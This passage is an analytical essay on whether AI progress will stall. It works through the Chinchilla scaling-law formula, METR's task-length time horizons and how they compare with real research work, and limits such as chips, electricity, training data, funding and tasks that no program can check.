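Overconfidence is still common, especially among people who sell AI. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists Sam Altman's expectation that fully autonomous AIs would join the workforce in 2025 among the forecasts that had failed by January. But most forecasters who answered set questions about language and mathematics after 2021 underestimated progress. Lowering those forecasts to correct for past optimism would have made them less accurate.

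### What a scaling law predicts

The case for continuation rests partly on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it predicts text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

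L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that training cannot remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built using these results, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values

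L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so increasing both tenfold requires about a hundred times as much. The last column below converts the loss into the probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token.

| Computing power | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 14.4% |
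| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 16.3% |
| 10,000 times | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.752 | 17.3% |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.123 and the next by only 0.061. Those who expect progress to continue can argue from these numbers that a company can estimate how much a larger model will improve before paying for it, which Lenat could not do with Cyc. Those who expect a stall can reply that each further improvement is smaller and costs more.

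The scaling-law formula can't settle whether progress will stall, because it predicts a model's loss, not its abilities. A small drop in loss may bring a large change in ability, and no scaling law had predicted GPT-3's high score on the Winograd schemas. The formula also leaves out later improvements in training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is trained to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeed.

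### The length of tasks that models can complete

METR's measure is closer to ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. Skilled people attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a computer marks the results. METR fits a curve that we can write as

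P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

where t is the time a person needs, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a three-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour task. The lengths describe difficulty. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

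| Model | Date | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If GPT-5's figure were exact, the length would have doubled about every two and a half months between August and February, but the range allows anything from about one month to five. The test had too few hard tasks. Even after METR expanded it to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 took people eight hours or more (METR (2026)). In May METR added a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

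In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Progress was still exponential on tasks that a computer can mark, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. The reasoning is sound, because a company can give reinforcement learning fifty times as much power by raising its share of the budget from 1% to 50%, but it can't do this twice. No slowdown had appeared by October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*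 (2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. With public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump and an otherwise steady rate.

### Weaknesses of the measure

The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every length were wrong by that factor, the trend would keep its slope and shift by

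log₂ 2.3 ≈ 1.2 doublings

or about five months if the length doubles every four. One possible bias could affect the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

Some tenfold increases in task length also add much more difficulty than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have made earlier progress look faster than it was. It can't explain the speed of progress since GPT-5, whose time horizon was already longer than 30 minutes.

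Task length may stop being a useful measure once agents can do very long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that one person usually has to fix a bug alone, but a team can divide a month's project into pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide up larger ones, they might be able to work on projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a project is itself difficult. Progress was fast enough that she soon raised her own forecast. In January she expected agents to reach tasks of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March she guessed more than 100.

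### From test tasks to ordinary work

As with any surrogate test, the serious question about METR's trend is whether it carries over to the work people care about. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. METR itself found that success rates drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program check it.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

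These results suggest that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of somewhat under three hours. METR had measured this length at about 12 hours for a model released eight months earlier, so test tasks are much easier for AI than OpenAI's own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a larger gap at an 80% success rate, where Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

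Part of that gap comes from using 80%. By the formula above, the length at 80% success is

t = h × 0.25^(1/b)

which is a quarter of h if b is 1, but only a sixteenth if b is 0.5. A real task can fail for reasons unrelated to its length, such as a missing piece of background, so b is probably smaller for real work. With these two values, a gap of 33 times at 80% would shrink to about 8 times at 50%. Naam also compares OpenAI's results with extrapolated METR values, since METR has no reliable measurements that high.

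His more worrying claim is that the gap is growing, because the length of OpenAI's real tasks rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If this continues, METR's trend will overstate useful progress by more each year. Progress on real tasks was still fast, with the odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rising from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, so some of that rise may have come from staff learning which tasks suit the agents. They may also have started handing over harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

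Outside OpenAI, Hong tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Models below that standard can still be useful. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people speeding up a training program with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. The pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, so it may overstate the newer model's advantage.

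### The 1990s and 2026 compared

| | Language forecasts for the 1990s | Forecasts at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured trend | Counts of words, rules or entries | Loss, test scores and task length |
| Cost of further improvement | No measurement of how cheap machine reading would become | A formula for loss, but none for abilities |
| Unseen tasks | Poor results outside prepared material | High marks on new exams, lower success on employees' tasks |
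| Commercial use | Narrow expert systems and edited translations | About $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

The most important difference between the earlier systems and today's models is how they do on unseen tasks. Cyc and the Georgetown program did badly outside the material people had prepared for them. Today's models do well on exams that teachers wrote after the models were trained. They do worse on ordinary work, but no program in the 1990s could attempt most of that work.

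A measured trend is less decisive, because some past forecasters had one too, and its value depends on how closely it tracks the ability being forecast. METR's measure falls somewhere between Moravec's computing power and Reddy's chess ratings, because it tracks performance directly but mostly on one kind of work.

Commercial success is the weakest reason to think progress won't stall. The market for expert systems was also booming shortly before it shrank. Revenue shows that customers find today's models useful, and it pays for larger ones, but it isn't enough to produce improvements that researchers don't know how to make.

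Some current forecasts resemble Lenat's in relying on a crossover after which the machine improves mostly by itself. Mowshowitz reports that a naive extrapolation of Anthropic's acceleration leads in less than a year to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. The evidence for such forecasts is better than Lenat's, since AI is already speeding up AI research. However, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate that research, although the model was a substantial step up on checkable tasks. A forecast that current trends will continue for another year or two doesn't depend on such a crossover.

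### What could end the trend

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. They thought there would be enough chips and electricity by 2030 to train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. At that growth rate, such an increase takes between six and seven years. If a chip shortage began to limit training, the largest training runs would grow more slowly, chip rental prices would rise, and finished data centres with electricity would stand partly empty.

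A shortage of electricity would instead leave chips unused. Sevilla's team expected a single site to have between one and five gigawatts available for training by 2030, roughly the output of one to five large nuclear reactors. Sequoia noted a few reported delays to data centres at the end of 2025. It suggested watching whether cloud companies start storing new AI chips in warehouses instead of installing them, which would show that they had the chips but lacked the buildings or power to use them. Delays alone are weaker evidence, because large construction projects are often late.

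METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic in October 2026 that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, because this material might help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as they once had to guess what Cyc could do.

Training text may run out sooner. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that models would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. The formula from Hoffmann's team shows what this would mean. With 300 trillion tokens and an unlimited number of parameters, the loss could not fall below

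1.69 + 410.7 ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.28 ≈ 1.73

Companies could then improve their models only by finding other data or by relying more on methods such as reinforcement learning, where models produce their own practice material. We would know this limit was holding models back if larger ones stopped getting better at predicting new text even though companies kept adding computing power. The length of tasks that models can complete might keep rising for a while, because it also depends on the later training.

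Loss of funding ended several earlier programmes, including Georgetown's in 1963. Present companies have far more money, and it comes from paying customers as well as investors. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in money at a rate of $100 billion a year, which every day and a half equals what Japan spent on the whole Fifth Generation project, ignoring inflation. But their costs are also high. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A company that sells AI at a profit pays less than list price for its own use, but a customer paying list price has to get that much value from it. If money became the limit, companies would cancel or postpone larger models even though chips and electricity were available. This would probably happen after revenue had grown more slowly than computing costs for some time.

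The most likely limit at present is work that no program can check. Reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every attempt. If a program can test a piece of code in one second, it can mark a million attempts in less than twelve days. An expert who needs an hour to judge a research plan, and works 2,000 hours a year, would take

1,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 500 years

Companies can hire more experts or have a second model judge, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. It may also take months to learn whether research has succeeded, so even a good judge can't grade a research plan right away.

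Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Still, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The lack of an automatic check has therefore slowed progress on such work without stopping it. Difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation, because writing code to serve models is easier to check than most research, yet it had the lowest success rate OpenAI published.

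If scores on checkable tasks kept rising for a year or more while expert ratings of open-ended work stayed flat, that would be a sign that this limit was holding back progress. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish, so a stall there could go unnoticed for longer than one in mathematics or programming.
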